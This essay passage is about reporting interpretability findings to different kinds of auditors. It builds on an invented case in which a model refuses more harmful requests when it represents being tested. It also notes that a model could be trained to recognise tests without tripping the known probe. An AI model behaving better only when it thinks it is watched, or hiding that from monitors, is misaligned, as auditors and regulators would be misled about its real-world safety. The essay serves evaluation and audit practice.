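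The compliance auditor also begins at 0.6. If general damage caused the fall, she is 90 per cent confident that the model keeps the developer's promise in ordinary use, but if the representation caused it, she is only 40 per cent confident. Writing c for her probability that the representation was the cause, her overall confidence is

0.9c′ + 0.4c, where c′ = 1 − c, or more simply 0.9 − 0.5c.

The auditor would lose 10 by accepting a misleading test and 2 by asking for a new one, so she should accept the test only if her confidence in it is above 0.8. Her confidence is 0.60 before she hears about the control and 0.45 afterwards. She would ask for a new test either way, so she doesn't need the control result to decide.

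If the control had come out the other way, with refusals falling just as far, the pattern would reverse.

| Auditor | Before the control | If refusals stay near 96 per cent | If refusals fall just as far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 0.95: uses the method | 0.99: uses the method | 0.69: doesn't use it |
| Engineer | 0.60: leaves the test alone | 0.90: rebuilds it | 0.15: leaves it alone |
| Compliance auditor | 0.60: asks for a new test | 0.90: asks for a new test | 0.15: accepts the test |

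The researcher and the compliance auditor now need the result, but the engineer doesn't. Until a developer has run a control, they therefore can't decide that only some readers will need to hear about it.

### What all three auditors need

Some information affects all three auditors' decisions. We can infer a common core from the case, although it is not a published standard and a different set of auditors might need a longer one. It could read as follows:

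> The model declined 96 per cent of 1,000 harmful requests in a test. When we suppressed its internal representation of being tested and repeated the same requests, it declined 81 per cent. We conclude that this representation was one cause of the high refusal rate. We tested one version of the model, in English only. We have not measured refusals in ordinary use, and we do not know why the model still declined most requests after we suppressed the representation.

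It contains five elements, and leaving out any of them could mislead all three auditors.

| Element | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Claim | Readers see that the representation was active and that refusals were high, but not that one helped cause the other |
| Contrast | They don't know what the team compared with the original test, and may think that 81 per cent is the score of another model |
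| Size of effect | They can't tell a fall to 81 per cent from a fall to 95, which would give none of them much reason to act |
| Scope | They apply the finding to other versions of the model or other languages |
| Known omissions | They take 81 per cent as the refusal rate in ordinary use, or think that the representation explains all the refusals |

A finding should report the number of requests along with the size of the effect. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is about 12 to 18 percentage points with 1,000 requests, but about 6 to 24 with 100.

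The report should also give both refusal rates, because a single figure for the change can make it look small or large. Refusals fell by less than a sixth, but the share of harmful requests the model accepted rose nearly fivefold, from 4 to 19 per cent.

### How this compares with Audit Cards

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) draw on 25 earlier works to propose a standard format for reporting the context of an AI evaluation. They ask auditors to report six kinds of information, and to justify their choices, state their assumptions and acknowledge limitations throughout. They scored 20 existing reports on each of the six, from 0 (nothing reported) to 2 (comprehensive). The scores measure how much the reports disclosed, not how good the evaluations were.

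| What an audit card includes | Average score | Counterpart in the core |
|---|---|---|
| Who the auditors are | 0.75 | None |
| What they evaluated, and for what purpose | 1.25 | Scope |
| How they evaluated it | 1.15 | Contrast and size of effect, in part |
| Their access and resources | 0.35 | None |
| How the developer or others chose and paid them | 0.15 | None |
| Independent review, corrections and a plain summary | 1.10 | None |

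The requirement to acknowledge limitations, on which the reports averaged 1.30, largely overlaps with the core's known omissions. But the audit card is for all kinds of evaluations, so it has no separate place for a causal claim or the contrast behind it. An auditor could add both to the description of methods.

The core lacks most of what readers need to decide whether to trust it. The researcher with access to the model may be able to repeat the experiment, but the compliance auditor can't, so she depends on information about the auditors' access, selection and payment, which existing reports covered worst. Staufer and colleagues also found that 12 of the 20 reports described the auditors' expertise, but only three gave their background.

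Those reports date from 2023 to early 2025, and practice may be improving. METR has said that its report on Anthropic will describe the limits of its access. Payment is still an issue. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly fund an evaluation by Accenture, a consultancy it already runs a joint business group with. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

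### One report for several audiences

A developer may have to write one report for all three auditors as well as regulators and the public. *AI Explanations as Boundary Objects* (2026) argues that researchers too often design explanations for one group at a time, even though decisions have to pass between people with different knowledge and authority. *GFGE* (2026) points out that the recipient of an account may interpret it through a different framework from the analyst's and so take it to mean something else.

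The phrase "representation of being tested" could easily cause this problem. The researcher will take it to mean a pattern of activations that tends to accompany test-like text, while the compliance auditor may think it means the model knew about the test and hid its real behaviour. In Nyrup and Robinson's terms, she would have the wrong semantic mapping.

Her mistake could have legal consequences. According to Hunton's summary of the Illinois law, developers must report any incident outside a controlled test in which a model deceives its developer to evade oversight in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophic harm. The invented finding comes from a controlled test and doesn't establish that the model deceived anyone. A report for several audiences should state both facts, even though the researcher doesn't need to be told.

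The simplest arrangement is probably to put the core first and each auditor's additions in a separate annex. The core should mention what the annexes contain, because a reader who sees no control may conclude there wasn't one. The developer could then leave the layers and the strength of the suppression out of a public summary without affecting the core. If it left out the 81 per cent figure or the warning about ordinary use, the summary would mislead even if every remaining sentence were true.

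A report can also support its conclusion well enough for one reader but not for another. METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic judged its models very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. Presumably METR had other reasons to agree, which someone who read only the report might not have.

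Someone who can explain a finding to each auditor is sometimes more helpful than a longer report. Nyrup and Robinson describe a hospital that used a model to detect sepsis and trained two nurses to turn its output into advice for each kind of specialist. An audit team could include someone who understands both activations and compliance and can answer questions that the report's writers did not expect.

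### When an auditor can't follow the mechanism

If the compliance auditor has no such colleague, she may have to rely on evidence that the developer's methods are reliable. A method that has usually been right gives her reason to believe its latest finding, but its track record doesn't explain why the model declined, because it didn't cause the model to do so.

Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, argue that doctors who use medical AI mainly need an *institutional explanation*, which gives them reasons to rely on the system. It covers what the designers were trying to achieve, how they worked with the people who would use the system, and how they will find and correct its failures. The paper compares this with surgery, where a patient who signs a consent form trusts the surgeon because of the training, certification and oversight behind the form rather than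 what the form says.

The compliance auditor should ask how the interpretability method has performed on cases like this one, because a single accuracy figure is a poor substitute for that evidence. Theunissen and Browning cite a Google system that detected a diabetic eye disease with about 90 per cent accuracy on well-lit, centred images. It was much less effective in real clinics, where many images were dark, blurred or off-centre. Similarly, a method that finds planted faults, as in AuditBench, may not find behaviour that nobody planted.

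The auditor should also ask what the method depends on. Theunissen and Browning quote a warning from Durán and Jongsma that explaining one opaque system with another only moves the problem. If the team used an AI model to label the representation, she needs to know how often such labels are right.

Evidence of reliability can be enough when a decision depends only on whether a claim is true. The hospital's clinicians wanted to know what data the model used, how its developers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support. They did not ask what had caused a patient's sepsis, because the treatment would be the same whatever the cause. Likewise, the compliance auditor can decide whether to accept the test without understanding suppression, if she has good reason to believe the core.

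A partial explanation is not enough when an auditor's decision depends on how the cause works. Suppose the developer offers to fix the test by deleting the word "test" from every request. Whether this would help depends on whether the representation responds to that word or to something else, such as an artificial style. The auditor can't learn which from the method's record, even if it is excellent. She needs the engineer's list of requests or the engineer's help.

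An outside evaluator can help readers see how much they are taking on trust. METR (2026) had access to the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models. In its March review of that report, METR tried to mark where its own conclusions relied on evidence the public could not see.

### When the auditor's question rests on a mistake

The model declined 96 per cent of harmful requests in the test, and 81 per cent in the same test after its representation of being tested was artificially suppressed. The compliance auditor might take the 81 per cent for the rate in ordinary use and ask why it is lower than the rate in the test. The developer could reply that the model represents being tested only during tests, which would seem to answer her question but would also confirm her mistake. The rate in ordinary use may be higher than 81 per cent if the suppression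 was too strong, or lower if it was too weak or if ordinary requests differ from those in the test.

A correct answer has to begin by correcting the question, as with Adam, who planned to eat both the apple and the pear. Otherwise the auditor may conclude that the developer has broken its promise to decline 90 per cent, which the finding doesn't establish. This error could be expensive in Illinois, where the bill allowed civil penalties of up to $3 million per violation, according to CBS News.

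The explainer should first check that the auditor has made a mistake and isn't just asking something the team can't answer. For example, "Why did it decline 96 per cent in the test, rather than whatever it declines in ordinary use?" is a reasonable question. The answer is that nobody has measured the rate in ordinary use, so nobody knows whether there is a difference to explain.

Nyrup and colleagues recommend treating explanation as an interaction. One advantage is that the developer can find out which foil the auditor has in mind, which they can't do by only sending a report. The developer could ask what share of harmful requests she now expects the model to decline in ordinary use and, if she replies "81 per cent", correct the misunderstanding at once. A redacted summary doesn't allow this exchange, so it has to include the correction from the start.

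### When the developer has reasons to omit something

The developer in the invented case could avoid all these difficulties by publishing only the 96 per cent figure, which is true. Without the suppression result, the compliance auditor would be 90 per cent confident that the model keeps the promise, and she would accept the test.

A developer can also make the explanation itself look reassuring. Huang and Hooker describe a study of insurance pricing that they published with Xin in 2025. Insurers often use a *partial dependence plot* to show how a model's predictions vary with one characteristic, such as age. For each age, the method substitutes that age into every customer's record and averages the predictions. Some of these records describe people who rarely exist, such as a very young driver with decades of experience. The researchers altered a model's predictions for such records. The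 plot then looked neutral on age, although the predictions for real customers were largely unchanged.

Suppose a model predicts the yearly cost of claims by an insurer's customers. Half of the customers are 20 and have driven for two years, and the other half are 60 and have driven for 40.

| Model | Age substituted | Prediction with 2 years' driving | Prediction with 40 years' driving | Average on the plot |
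|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | £800 | £800 | £800 |
| Original | 60 | £400 | £400 | £400 |
| Altered | 20 | £800 | £0 | £400 |
| Altered | 60 | £400 | £400 | £400 |

The predictions change only for 20-year-olds who have driven for 40 years. No such people exist, so every real customer gets the same prediction as before, but the plot no longer shows any effect of age.

Huang and Hooker recommend that organisations ask what an interpretability tool actually measures and check the model's output for groups of real customers. They also advise treating plots as signals rather than proof, and employing people who can challenge a model as well as read reports about it.

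A developer could similarly train our invented model so that the known representation stays inactive during tests, while the model recognises them in some other way. Suppressing the representation would then change nothing, and the auditors might wrongly conclude that the model behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test. To rule this out, they would have to compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, as Huang and Hooker recommend checking real customers.

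Developers can also have good reasons to withhold information. Anthropic says some of what it knows would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. But NDTV reports that information a company regards as intellectual property may be relevant to a model's risks. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

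Evaluators also leave things out. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR acknowledges that it sometimes omitted unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions but wants clearer standards for what developers should disclose to assessors and the public.

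Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start from a developer's safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. This gives evaluators a reason to look for evidence that the developer did not offer. From 2027, the Illinois law will also help by prohibiting material misrepresentations about catastrophic risk. It is less clear how the ban would apply to a report that includes the 96 per cent figure but omits the 81 per cent figure.

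The invented case suggests further precautions that are not in these published recommendations. The developer and the auditors could agree on the five elements of the core before anyone sees the results, and the auditors could choose at least one of the contrasts. The developer could note which element each redaction affects. It could also list every suppression its team tried, including those that had no effect, so that auditors can ask about the ones left out of the finding.
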